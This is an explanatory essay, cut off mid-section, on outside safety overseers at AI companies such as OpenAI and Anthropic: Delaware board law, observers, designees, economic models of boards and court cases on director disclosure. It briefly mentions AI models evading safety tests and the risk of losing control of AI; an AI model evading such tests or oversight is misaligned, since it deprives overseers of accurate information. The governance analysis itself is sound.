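# Board seats for outside overseers at AI companies

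## What a board seat gives an outside overseer

A company's board of directors oversees its managers. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and can replace the people who run the business. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, who look after the shareholders' money. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are set up differently. Their founders worried that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do enormous damage if profit alone guided its development, so both companies have given people outside management some formal power.

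Some legal scholars would go further. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, suggested that regulators could insist on government-appointed directors or board observers, or on directors chosen by AI safety organisations. They envisaged government appointees holding one or a few seats, not a majority, which would give regulators "valuable information and some voice in decisions" without control of the company. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, proposed changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board.

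An outside overseer is someone from outside management who checks what the company does, here mainly on safety. Supporters of giving overseers board seats expect early warnings and better decisions. A company's managers may well expect leaks, especially if the overseer has friends at a competitor or money invested in one. Both expectations depend on what a seat gives the overseer, much of which is set by law.

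### Votes, records and duties

Most of the relevant rules come from Delaware, the state where most large US companies incorporate. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board either manages the business itself or directs those who do. Each board member, called a director, normally has one vote, though a company's charter can give some directors more or less. Decisions require a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting.

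A single overseer on a board of seven can lose every vote. The overseer's one procedural power comes from the rule that a board can act without meeting only if every member consents. By withholding consent, the overseer can force a discussion, which gives them time and a chance to ask questions but not a veto.

A board's most important decision is who runs the company. Delaware law lets a company's bylaws or its board determine how officers are chosen and removed, and Fan and Nguyen list hiring and firing senior management among the main things that investors gain from controlling a startup's board. OpenAI's board used this power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Its legal power was not enough to keep him out, and he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes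 Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

A board seat also gives an overseer access to company records. Under the Delaware Code, a director may examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the position, and if the company refuses, it has to prove in court that the purpose was improper. Shareholders, by contrast, must show a proper purpose themselves before they see most records, and a court will usually give them only formal documents such as minutes and board papers. The rest of the board also cannot easily give one director less information than the others get. The law firm Duane Morris reports a 2019 Delaware ruling that a director who demands records should generally have access at least equal to that of the other directors.

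A director's right to request information helps only as far as the director knows what to ask for. An overseer who never hears that a safety test failed, for example, has no reason to request the results. Directors learn most of what they know from papers that management prepares, and Delaware law protects directors who rely on those papers in good faith.

In return, directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. *The Delaware Way*, an explanation of the law on the state's website, describes this duty as owed to the corporation and its stockholders. Loyalty includes confidentiality, so a director may not share the company's non-public information without authority.

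That duty is hardest for a designee, a director whom a particular investor, donor or trust has put on the board. Yasmin Razavi was one in October 2026, when she held the Anthropic board seat that belonged to the company's preferred shareholders, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). A designee has the same duties as the other directors but also has a sponsor who may want to know what happened in board meetings. Dearlove (2020), writing on Delaware law, noted that the question of what a designee may tell the sponsor becomes especially acute when the sponsor is a competitor. Laster and Zeberkiewicz (2014) warned that a board majority should think hard before it excludes an investor's director from fundamental matters, and that the director's ties to the investor invite claims of disloyalty.

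The rules on removal add to the designee's double position. Where one class of shares elects a director, only the holders of that class can remove the director without cause. A safety body with its own class of shares could protect its designee from angry founders and investors, but it could still remove the designee without cause itself.

### Observers, committees and appointing bodies

An outside overseer could instead be a board observer, who may attend meetings and read board papers but has no vote. Gasaway and Winter explain in *The Board Observer* that an observer also has no fiduciary duty, and that both the right to information and the obligation to keep it secret come from a contract with the company. Observers are common in private companies but very rare in publicly traded ones. In a January 2024 survey by the National Venture Capital Association, 82% of responding venture funds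 used observers. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and a competitor, obtained a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board after Altman's return and later gave it up.

Observers' contracts tend to bar them from hearing a company's legal advice, because their presence would usually destroy its confidentiality. Observers from a possible competitor are often barred from hearing trade secrets too. Lawyers are likely to be involved early after a serious safety incident, so an observer whose task was safety could miss the most important meeting.

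A board committee is one or more directors to whom the board delegates part of its work. Within that remit, it can use the board's full powers, but it cannot change the bylaws or approve most matters that legally require a shareholder vote. A committee's power therefore depends on the resolution that created it. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic has a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?* (The Standard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's committee had two members when the company filed to go public.

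Overseers can also choose directors without sitting on the board themselves. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the trustees wanted a new chief executive, they would have to persuade their directors or replace them.

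| | Vote | Information | Power to dismiss | Duties owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting director | Normally one | Company records, for purposes related to the role | A share in the board's decision on the chief executive | Care and loyalty to the company, including confidentiality |
| Board observer | None | What the contract allows, often without legal advice or trade secrets | None | What the contract contains; no fiduciary duty |
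| Board committee | Majority of its members, on matters the board delegates | As for other directors | Only if the board delegates it | As for other directors |
| Outside body that appoints directors | None at board meetings | Formal records if it holds shares; more only by agreement | Over its own directors, not the chief executive | Those in its founding document |

In this table, roles with more access to information also carry more obligations, and directors have the most of both. An observer can negotiate looser secrecy terms, but a company that agrees to them has good reason to show the observer less.

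### Nonprofit parents and public benefit corporations

If the duty of loyalty requires directors to serve shareholders, a safety overseer on the board may not be free to vote to delay a profitable product. OpenAI and Anthropic have used two legal forms that weaken this duty to shareholders.

Under nonprofit control, a nonprofit's board has the final say over a business. A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its directors or sue them. The directors owe loyalty to its mission and typically choose their own successors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and added a for-profit company beneath it when donations fell short. It reorganised in 2025, but the nonprofit kept its own board, and the safety committee draws its members from that board. Shareholders' inability to remove directors is a strength of this form, but McDonnell and Rozenshtein observed that it also makes directors hard to hold to account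 if they drift from the mission or misunderstand it.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated purpose. Directors have wide discretion in striking this balance, because a director meets the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it.

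In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), shareholders challenged the sale of a public benefit corporation in the Delaware Court of Chancery. The judge concluded that the corporation's directors did not have to pursue the highest price alone, as directors of an ordinary company must in such a sale, and that the shareholders had not pleaded enough to overcome the statutory protection. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes the ruling as the court's first on this type of company.

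The protection covers an overseer who votes to hold back a model for safety's sake, and it equally covers a colleague who weighs the same interests and votes to release it. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance those interests, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The Standard reported that Anthropic was expected to be valued at $1.5 trillion. Many investors could meet the threshold at that valuation, but a person harmed by an unsafe model could not sue on that ground without owning enough shares. McDonnell and Rozenshtein thought the legal form did little on its own, because a company can use the public purpose as a pretext, and they put more weight on who picks the directors.

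### Three kinds of overseer

An independent director is a voting board member with no job at the company and no material financial tie to it, so they can disagree with the chief executive without risking a salary. But an independent director whose expertise is in banking, for example, may know very little about how an AI model can evade a safety test.

A mission-chosen overseer has the seat because of a cause, such as safety. Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems under human control, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce that risk if it rose to the occasion. He also asked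 outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify, and not to read his arrival as an endorsement. Directors of this kind bring expertise and motivation, but other directors may suspect that they have made up their minds in advance.

A rival-aligned overseer is a director or observer with strong personal, financial or professional ties to a competitor, such as shares, a past or future job, a shared donor or a marriage. These ties do not prove bad intent. Someone from a competing laboratory may understand the technology better than anyone else on the board and may look harder for faults, which would make them useful as a monitor but also as a spy for the competitor.

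A director can be independent of an AI company and still have a conflict of interest. For example, a safety researcher who has never worked for the company and owns none of its shares might join the board to oversee safety while married to an executive at a competitor. The label "independent" would not reveal this conflict. For listed companies, Delaware law presumes that a director is disinterested in a deal if the board finds that the director meets the stock exchange's standard of independence from the corporation, and a director can meet that standard while heavily invested in a competitor. The statute also considers wider family, financial and work relationships, but only deal by deal, and a decision to delay a model may not involve a deal.

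### Constructive monitoring and adversarial use

Constructive monitoring requires that the overseer learn of a problem in time and raise it inside the company, and that the company decide differently as a result. An overseer who learns of a problem after a model's release is too late to prevent it, and one whose warnings the board records but ignores has no effect. The last condition is the hardest to establish from outside, because managers might have changed course anyway.

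Adversarial use means gathering information for an outside party, or publishing it to harm the company. A director who quietly describes a training method to a friend at a competitor has made adversarial use of the seat. Such disclosures may never be discovered, so known cases probably understate how often this happens. Many overseers will attend meetings and read the papers without using the seat adversarially or changing anything at the company.

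Harm to the company does not determine whether a director's disclosure is justified. Suppose a director discovers that the company released a model without finishing a safety test it had promised to run. She might send the test records to a regulator, or to a competitor that then briefs journalists a week before a major sale. In both cases she discloses the same records, the company suffers similar embarrassment, and she can say that the public needed to know, which she may sincerely believe.

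Three tests help to separate disclosure in the public interest from disclosure for a rival's gain:

- *Who receives the information?* A regulator or a court can act on a danger and has duties of its own. A competitor's main use for the information is commercial. The press is the difficult case, since whatever a newspaper prints reaches the public and the competitor on the same morning.
- *For what purpose?* Motives are hard to see, but the contents of a disclosure are easier to examine. Records of the missing test bear on safety. If product plans and customer prices travel with them, safety does not explain why. Timing counts too, as does any job or payment that follows.
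- *Did the overseer try the inside channels?* A director can question the chief executive, take the matter to a committee or ask for a vote. Someone who did all this and failed has a much better case for going outside than someone who went straight to a reporter.

None of the three tests is decisive alone. Inside channels may be useless if the person under suspicion controls them, and an urgent danger may leave no time to try them. A director with a grudge can raise a concern once at a meeting just to have it in the minutes. The tests also work best for an individual who acts alone. When OpenAI's directors announced in 2023 that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, the statement hurt the company badly, but the directors made it as a board and had the authority to do so.

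## What economic models of boards predict

An overseer on the board can act only on problems they know about, and the chief executive controls much of what the board hears. Economists have studied this problem with simplified models of a company. They assume what each person wants and knows, then work out how each would behave. They designed these models for ordinary profit-seeking companies, so the predictions apply to AI companies only as far as the assumptions do.

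### Why a stricter board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive, who welcomes the advice but not the monitoring. The board does both jobs better when it knows more about the company, so the chief executive has reasons both to share information and to withhold it.

Adams and Ferreira (2005), in a working paper of the same title, laid out the model in steps:

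1. Shareholders hire a chief executive and elect a board, and they choose how independent the board will be. Directors whose careers depend on the chief executive find it costlier to monitor, so a more independent board monitors harder.
2. The company faces an unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new line of business. The chief executive learns something that bears on it. Sometimes the board learns it too. If not, the chief executive chooses whether to reveal it.
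3. The board gathers some information of its own and decides how intensively to monitor.
4. If the monitoring succeeds, the board takes over the decision and imposes the project it prefers. If it fails, the chief executive decides, and the board can only advise. It may slant its advice to influence the choice.

Monitoring in this model means overruling the chief executive. At the second step, the chief executive expects a very independent board to use any information it receives to take over the decision. Past a certain degree of independence, the chief executive therefore stops sharing information. Shareholders can also foresee this, and they may do better with a friendlier board that monitors less but learns more from the chief executive.

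A friendlier board is better only if its advice is useful and the chief executive knows things the board is unlikely to discover by itself. If the board could easily discover them, shareholders would give up some monitoring and get nothing in return. The friendlier board still monitors, but less intensively, so the model does not support having a board that approves everything.

Some European countries, including Germany, split the board into two tiers, one to manage the company and the other to supervise it. If advisers and supervisors sit on separate boards, the chief executive can confide in the advisers without helping the supervisors intervene. Adams and Ferreira found that making the board more independent can hurt shareholders with one board but not with two. Even so, a single board achieves the best possible result for shareholders more often, and the two-tier system is sometimes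 the second-best choice.

The two-tier solution lets the chief executive speak frankly with the advisers by keeping the supervisors out of the conversation, so a safety overseer among the supervisors would need another source of information. Adams and Ferreira suggested that committees, such as the audit committee that checks a company's accounts, can achieve some of the same separation within a single board. A safety committee could do this too, although members who also advise the chief executive as ordinary directors would hear much of the same information.

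Several of the model's assumptions fit AI companies badly. In the basic version, shareholders choose the board and the board shares their goals, which is not true of OpenAI's nonprofit board or of most of Anthropic's directors. The chief executive in the model also has information without having to seek it. But an AI company has to decide whether to test its systems for dangerous abilities, and a chief executive who expects a strict board to act on a bad result could choose not to run the test. However, the company's researchers and engineers also know a great deal about its systems, so the board could get information from them as well as from the chief executive.

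### A worked illustration

In the models above, directors keep secrets. Adding the chance of a leak lets us compare a strict independent director with a rival-aligned one. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose an executive is deciding whether to tell an overseer about a problem. The overseer's advice would be worth *A* to the executive. There is a chance *p* that the overseer will respond by getting the board to intervene, which would cost the executive *C*, and a chance *q* that the information will leak, which would cost *L*. The executive shares the information if

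*A* > *pC* + *qL*.

Let *A* be 10, *C* be 40 and *L* be 100. The last column of the table adds an expected penalty of 10 for withholding information.

| Overseer | Chance of intervention (*p*) | Chance of a leak (*q*) | Expected cost of sharing | Does the executive share? | With a penalty of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly director | 0.1 | 0.01 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Strict independent director | 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 + 1 = 13 | No | Yes |
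| Rival-aligned director | 0.3 | 0.2 | 12 + 20 = 32 | No | No |

The executive withholds information from the strict independent director almost entirely because of the risk of intervention. Even if the director never leaked, the executive would still withhold it, because the loss from sharing would be 12. The penalty for withholding does help, because the executive then weighs the loss from sharing against 20, the value of the advice plus the penalty avoided. The executive would then confide in a strict director as long as the chance of a leak stayed below 8%.

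Making the rival-aligned director as lenient as the friendly one would not be enough to make the executive share information, because the executive would still lose 24 by sharing. The executive would share information with the rival-aligned director described in the table only if the penalty exceeded 22.

Expertise can also change the result. If a strict director's advice were worth 15, the executive would share even without a penalty. This is a good reason to appoint safety overseers who understand the technology, though an executive who already has a strong safety team may value their advice less.

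A penalty for withholding information works only if someone can detect it. An expected penalty of 10, for example, could be a one-in-five chance of being caught and losing 50. Adams and Ferreira considered contracts that punish silence but set them aside, because directors spend little time at the company and may not know what information they need. A chief executive who reports nothing may also have nothing to report. An AI company could make a missing report easier to notice by fixing in advance which tests it will run and when the results must reach the board.

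The example favors the friendly director by assuming the same chance of intervention whatever the executive shares. Even a friendly director is more likely to intervene over a failed safety test than over a delayed product, so the executive may share ordinary business problems with that director and still hide the failed test.

### How successful chief executives get weaker monitors

The models discussed so far assume that shareholders choose how independent the overseer is. In a 1998 model, the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach argued that chief executives influence this too. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) explains how that model works.

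The directors first see how the company performs under its chief executive and revise their opinion of the chief executive's ability. They can then dismiss the chief executive or negotiate over pay and who sits on the board. Afterwards, the directors decide whether to pay for more information about the chief executive's ability. A more independent board is more likely to do so. The chief executive would rather they didn't, because more information can only increase the risk of dismissal.

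A chief executive with good results is hard to replace and can ask for higher pay and friendlier directors. The current directors find it easier to agree to the friendlier directors. They think the board's independence is about right, so they see little harm in reducing it slightly, while even a small pay rise costs the company money. Oversight therefore weakens after success, though no one set out to weaken it. A chief executive with poor results gets no such concessions and may lose the job.

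Some evidence supports this pattern. Adams and colleagues cite Boone and colleagues, who found that boards were less independent at companies whose chief executives had served longer and owned more shares. Baker and Gompers found no significant link between length of service and board independence, though their other measures of bargaining power fitted the prediction.

The model assumes that directors and the chief executive negotiate over who fills vacancies. Formally, Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit board take that decision away from the chief executive. But a chief executive's bargaining power comes from being hard to replace, which an appointment rule does not change. Altman's return to OpenAI is a strong example of such bargaining power. The model also assumes that directors judge the chief executive's ability by profits, which are a poor measure of safety. An AI company's chief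 executive may therefore be most powerful just after launching a very capable and popular AI model, when an overseer might have most reason to ask questions.

A single overseer may have trouble speaking up even on a board that the chief executive has not shaped. Adams and colleagues describe a 1998 model by Warther in which each director privately receives a sign of how good the chief executive is. A director who reports a bad sign risks losing the seat if most colleagues disagree. If overseers of AI companies face the same risk, a director with doubts about a safety test might wait for someone else to raise them. A seat that the chief executive and the other directors cannot take away would make it easier to be the first to raise doubts.

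### When outsiders should control the board

Some proposals would give overseers a majority, or control over particular decisions. Harris and Raviv (2005), in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, a draft of an article that appeared in 2008, asked when shareholders would want outsiders in control. Their board has insiders, who work for the company, and outsiders, who do not. It has to choose the company's scale, *s*, and profit is

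profit = *π₀* − (*s* − (*a* + *p*))².

Here *π₀* is the most the company could earn. The insiders know *a*, and the outsiders can learn *p* (which no longer means the chance of intervention) if they make the effort. The most profitable scale is *a* + *p*, and profit falls with the square of the distance from it. The outsiders want the highest profit. The insiders enjoy running something bigger and prefer *a* + *p* + *b*, where *b* measures their bias.

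Whichever group controls the board can decide for itself or leave the decision to the other group. Neither group tells the other everything. Outsiders know that insiders have a reason to exaggerate, so insiders can credibly give only a range, not an exact figure. The more biased the insiders are, the less precise the range. Suppose *a* could be anything from 0 to 100. In the model, insiders with a bias of 1 can say which of seven ranges *a* falls in. With a bias of 10, they can say only whether it is above or below 30. With a bias of 25 or more, they can say nothing useful.

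Harris and Raviv found that outsiders should control the board if insiders' and outsiders' information is about equally important, provided that outsiders find it worth the effort to become informed. Insiders should control it if their information is far more important. In the clearest case, it must matter more than six times as much as the outsiders' information and also outweigh the harm from the insiders' bias. A larger bias usually strengthens the case for outsider control, but not always, because more biased insiders also tell outsiders less.

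Who controls the board also affects how hard outsiders work. Insiders in charge never hand a decision to uninformed outsiders, so outsiders who want influence may have a stronger reason to study the company. Adding outsiders has mixed effects because each one relies more on the others to do the work, so five safety overseers might together learn less than two who each felt responsible.

Harris and Raviv expected young technology companies to have insiders in control and few outsiders on the board, since insiders know so much more. Taken at face value, this weighs against giving outsiders control of AI companies' boards. The bias in the model fits these companies well, since managers could plausibly want to build larger AI models and release them sooner than outsiders would like. However, *b* includes only the owners' losses from this bias. Including the public's losses would make the bias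 larger, which usually favours control by outsiders, but it would also reduce what insiders tell them. Outsiders could end up with the power to stop a release without enough information to judge whether they should.

Some of the other assumptions are doubtful too. The outsiders in the model represent the owners perfectly. An overseer aligned with a rival does not, and one chosen to serve a mission may not want to. Harris and Raviv also assumed that insiders do not control the selection of directors, but Hermalin and Weisbach's model leads one to expect that they will. In the profit formula, a company loses as much by being slightly too small as by being slightly too big, but releasing a dangerous AI model and delaying a safe one are unlikely to be equally bad mistakes.

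Outsiders who know little can still be useful if they have a veto. Harris and Raviv describe work by Gillette and colleagues (2003) in which insiders want every project approved, uninformed outsiders can block any of them, and the average project loses money. In theory, the outsiders might block everything, or the insiders might put through only the good projects. In experiments, the second outcome occurred in the vast majority of cases. An overseer who can halt a model's release might get the same benefit if managers believe that releases will be blocked by default. The benefit is harder to sustain when the average release makes money. Harris and Raviv suspected that people would then approve everything.

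### The case for an overseer who might publish

In all these models, the chief executive fears what the board might do with information. That fear can also improve behaviour, because managers who expect an overseer to expose misconduct may decide against it. The overseer could then have a large effect without publishing anything. In Mace's 1971 study of directors, which Adams and colleagues discuss, discipline came largely from managers' knowledge that they would have to appear before a board of their peers. An overseer who could credibly threaten publicity would give managers more to worry about. Adams and Ferreira observed that board intervention harms a chief executive more once it becomes public, because subordinates may lose respect for the executive and other companies may lose interest in hiring him or her.

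In another example with invented numbers, an executive could save 15 by skipping a safety test that the company has promised to run, but would lose 100 if an overseer published that fact. The overseer has a 50% chance of finding out and, if so, a 40% chance of publishing. The expected loss from skipping the test is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100, or 20, which is more than the 15 saved, so the executive runs it. If the overseer were instead a friendly director, equally likely to find out but with only a 2% chance of then publishing, the expected loss would be 1 and the executive would skip the test.

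The executive can also hide the evidence, which weakens this argument. If doing so reduces the overseer's chance of finding out from 50% to 20%, the expected cost falls to 8 and the executive again gains by skipping the test. Deterrence therefore requires a source of information that the executive does not control, such as staff who will talk to the board or test records that go to it automatically. Adams and colleagues doubted that boards could detect misconduct directly and thought that they depended on outside auditors, regulators and sometimes the news media.

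For the threat to deter misconduct, misconduct must also increase the risk of a damaging leak. Suppose a rival-aligned overseer has a 20% chance of leaking something damaging whether or not the company runs its tests. The company then expects to lose 20 either way, so the threat gives it no reason to run them. An overseer who leaks indiscriminately also gives managers a strong reason to share as little as possible.

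It is hard to find an overseer whose threat to publish is both credible and conditional on the company doing something wrong. Most directors would breach their duty of confidentiality by publishing and might lose their seats, so managers may not believe that they would do it. A threat from a rival-aligned overseer is easier to believe because they could benefit from publishing, but they could benefit even when the company has done nothing wrong. An overseer with a recognised right to report safety problems to a regulator would be a better deterrent, since they would risk less by reporting and would not give the company's secrets to a competitor.

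The model closest to the case of a rival-aligned overseer is by Graziano and Luporini (2005), which Adams and colleagues summarise. In it, a large shareholder on the board is the only person willing to bear the cost of monitoring, but also gains privately if the company follows certain strategies. Under these conditions, it can be better to let the shareholder monitor without a say over strategy, as a two-tier board allows. For an AI company, this would suggest letting a rival-aligned overseer inspect safety work without voting on products. That would stop the overseer from steering the company to a competitor's advantage, but it would not prevent leaks.

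### Harm to people outside the company

The main versions of these models judge a board by what it does for the owners. Adams and Ferreira relaxed this assumption in an extension, noting that some American states let directors consider other people's interests and that German workers have representatives on supervisory boards. They found that a board gives better advice when its preferences are closer to the manager's. By this reasoning, a safety overseer who cares mainly about the public would be a worse adviser to the chief executive, but the chief executive's satisfaction with the advice is a poor measure of whether such an overseer is serving their purpose.

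In a model by Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues, described by Adams and colleagues, a board may sensibly let a chief executive pursue a losing project because the result reveals the executive's ability. The owners can absorb one bad project and hire someone else. But if the project is an AI model that helps someone carry out a serious attack, much of the loss falls on people who aren't shareholders, and replacing the chief executive doesn't undo it.

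The formula from the first illustration also leaves out harm to the public. Suppose that telling the rival-aligned director about a failed test would prevent, on average, public harm worth 500. The executive still compares a benefit of 10 with a cost of 32 and says nothing. Someone who counted the 500 might want a penalty well above 22, or prefer to send the test result to an overseer the company has less reason to fear.

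## What the law lets a director see and disclose

Delaware law gives a company few grounds to refuse a director who asks for safety test results, but an executive can keep quiet about a failed test if no director asks. The law is less clear about whom the director may tell about the results.

### Access to company records

Under section 220 of the Delaware Code, as reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack, shareholders who want more than formal documents must generally show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. Directors don't have to meet this standard and can examine "other corporate records", a phrase the section does not define. A safety overseer with a board seat could plausibly rely on that phrase to request raw test results or engineers' emails that never reached the board.

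A dispute at Morgans Hotel Group shows how far a director's right to information extends. Jason Kalisman was a director of the company and a founder of OTK Associates, its largest shareholder. In March 2013, OTK announced that it would nominate candidates for seven of the eight board seats. The other directors were secretly preparing a deal with investors controlled by one of those directors, and the company's lawyer told Kalisman that no transaction was under consideration. Days later, he received eleven documents totaling more than 380 pages for a vote the next day. The board approved the deal over his objections. He sued and asked for the legal advice behind the deal.

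In *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, Laster (2013), a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, granted Kalisman most of the information he sought. Laster called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered" and held that it covers legal advice to the board, because the directors are all joint clients of the board's lawyers. The company feared that Kalisman would misuse the material, but Laster held that such a fear does not justify refusing a director, since the company can sue if misuse occurs. Concrete evidence that a director plans to misuse the material might justify a refusal. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Court of Chancery Guidance for Dealing with Dissident Directors* (2013) reports that at a later hearing the court found, on a preliminary record, that the board had deprived Kalisman of his right to participate.

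Laster recognised three limits on a director's access to legal advice, and an AI company could use any of them against a safety overseer:

- *Agreement in advance.* A company could make the overseer sign away some access before joining. Laster noted that courts had not fully settled how much a director can give up this way.
- *A separate committee.* The board can openly form a committee without the overseer, and the committee can hire its own lawyers. A board might do this to investigate a safety incident if it distrusted a rival-aligned overseer.
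- *Conflict with the company.* The board can withhold legal advice once the director can no longer reasonably expect its lawyers to be acting for them too. Kalisman lost access to advice on the disputed deal from the day of the vote.

These limits concern legal advice, so a company would find it harder to use them to withhold test results. It could still argue that the director wants the results for an improper purpose. Laster cited a 2006 case in which a court accepted such an argument. The director represented a shareholder who wanted to sell its shares, and his pay depended on the price. A court would presumably also find an improper purpose if a director asked for training methods to help a competitor.

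Observers get their access from their contracts, so they cannot use section 220(d), the part of the statute that gives directors the right to inspect the company's books and records. If the company leaves an observer out of a meeting, the observer can claim only that the company broke the contract.

In *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals Inc* (2019, reproduced by Justia), a US appeals court compared directors with non-voting board observers. Tibet Pharmaceuticals had let the bank arranging its share sale choose two observers. The sale documents did not disclose that the company's main business had defaulted on a government loan. Investors lost money and sued the observers under a law that makes directors, and people with similar functions, liable for such omissions.

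The court ruled that the observers' functions were not similar to those of directors. The observers could not vote, their loyalty was to the bank, and their positions would end automatically, and shareholders could not vote them out. The court compared them to an outside investment analyst, who may have access to a company's managers and influence over them but has no formal power. One judge dissented, arguing that the majority had read "similar" too narrowly.

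The court in *Obasi* decided who could be sued under one securities law, not what observers may see. The law firm Locke Lord points out that the ruling binds only the Third Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Delaware. Still, the court's reasoning suggests that a safety observer would face less legal risk than a director but have much less to rely on if the company stopped sharing information. The observer's contract would therefore need to specify which test results the company must send, how soon, and whom the observer may tell.

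### What a designee may tell the sponsor

Designees can share confidential information more freely than other directors, at least with the shareholder who appointed them. In *Kalisman*, Laster wrote that when everyone understands a director to be a shareholder's representative, the shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. He did not have to apply this principle, because Kalisman had promised not to share privileged material with OTK.

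Lawyers disagreed about how much to read into Laster's statement. Kirkland & Ellis (2016) read Delaware's default position as allowing a designee to share information with the fund that nominated them, unless something prohibits it. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013) argued that the statement conflicted with a 1993 decision by the same court.

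In *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al*, Fioravanti (2024) reviewed three decades of cases and identified two situations in which a director may share confidential information with a shareholder. In one, the shareholder put the director on the board through a contractual right or its own voting power. In the other, the director also controls the shareholder or owes it a fiduciary duty. Judges have said that a venture capitalist who manages a fund and sits on the board of a company it owns has only one brain, meaning that he cannot forget what he learned as a director when he works for the fund.

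The shareholder is not allowed to pass the information on and may face limits on trading the company's shares while it has the information. Fioravanti also did not rule out other situations in which sharing might be allowed.

A safety trust that elects directors through its own class of shares would seem to fit the first situation. A safety charity that only suggested a candidate would not, nor would a competitor whose former employee happened to join the board. Government-appointed directors are harder to place because the cases Fioravanti reviewed all concern shareholders. Legislators creating such seats would have to specify what the appointees could tell the government.

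### Two directors who shared too much

Fioravanti's ruling concerned a director of Illumina, which makes genetic analysis systems. In 2021, Illumina bought GRAIL, a cancer-testing company, while European regulators were still reviewing the deal. The regulators later fined Illumina €432 million and ordered it to sell GRAIL. The investor Carl Icahn, whose companies owned about 1.4% of Illumina, proposed three candidates for its board. Shareholders elected one of them, Andrew Teno, who worked for another Icahn company.

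Teno agreed to follow Illumina's code of conduct, which barred him from sharing confidential information. He then gave Icahn confidential material, including legal advice, and Icahn's companies used it to write a lawsuit against current and former Illumina directors. Teno said he had told another director at a dinner that he passed "the important stuff" to Icahn, and that nobody had objected. Fioravanti was not persuaded. Icahn's companies had no contractual right to appoint a director and too few votes to elect one themselves, and Teno was only an employee of an Icahn business.

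Fioravanti struck the parts of the complaint that relied on the leaked material. Icahn's companies had filed the complaint confidentially, but he reasoned that this did not matter because they should not have had the information at all. He also noted that they had already asked to inspect Illumina's records as shareholders. Illumina had offered them some documents in return for a confidentiality agreement, and they had not replied. He did not want Teno's seat to become a way around that process. The Delaware Supreme Court refused an early appeal in *Icahn Partners LP v. Francis deSouza* (2024), so it did not decide whether he was right.

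The second director, Simon Michael, arguably had a better motive. He sat on the board of Shocking Technologies, a startup developing materials to protect electronics from static electricity. Investors in his group of shares had supplied about 60% of the company's capital but could choose only one of six directors. Michael thought the chief executive wanted too much pay and had too much control over the board. In an email to another investor, he described a "big Stick" plan to use the company's need for money to force a change.

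By late 2011, the company was running out of cash, and Littelfuse, an existing investor, was its only likely source of more. Michael told Littelfuse's representative that no other investor was available and urged him to use this leverage to get better terms, perhaps including a board seat. Littelfuse still invested $3 million as planned, and another $10 million the following April.

In *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Simon J. Michael*, Noble (2012) ruled that Michael had breached his duty of loyalty. Noble wrote that a director may campaign for a different board, but may not threaten the company's survival to get one or give confidential information to a party negotiating against it. Good intentions did not excuse conduct that would foreseeably cause serious harm. Noble awarded no damages, though, because he could not find that the breach had materially affected Littelfuse's investments.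 He also refused to make Michael pay the company's legal fees, partly because a board majority could use the threat of such fees to silence a dissenter.

Michael had also criticised the chief executive openly at a shareholders' meeting. This seems to have harmed the company more than the leak did, since Littelfuse afterwards decided against a further investment of perhaps $10–15 million that it had been considering. Noble treated the criticism as legitimate debate. A director can therefore lawfully do a company considerable harm by arguing their case to shareholders, provided they don't disclose its secrets.

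*Shocking* is a weak precedent. The Court of Chancery vacated its decision in May 2015, according to an update by the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog (2012). The decision also had limited relevance to safety because Michael's information was not about wrongdoing, as the law firm Morris James pointed out. Neither case required a judge to decide whether a director may reveal that a company is endangering the public.

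The remedies were also mild. Icahn's companies lost parts of a complaint, and Michael had to pay court costs. Both companies could trace the leak because Teno's information appeared in a lawsuit, and Shocking had emails, phone records and testimony from the man Michael had called. A director who described a training method to a friend at a competing laboratory might leave no such evidence.

### Directors who also serve a rival

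US competition law can keep some overseers with ties to a rival company off the board. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law, prohibits many interlocks, in which one person serves two competing companies. Enforcers do not have to show that the person passed on secrets or that the companies colluded.

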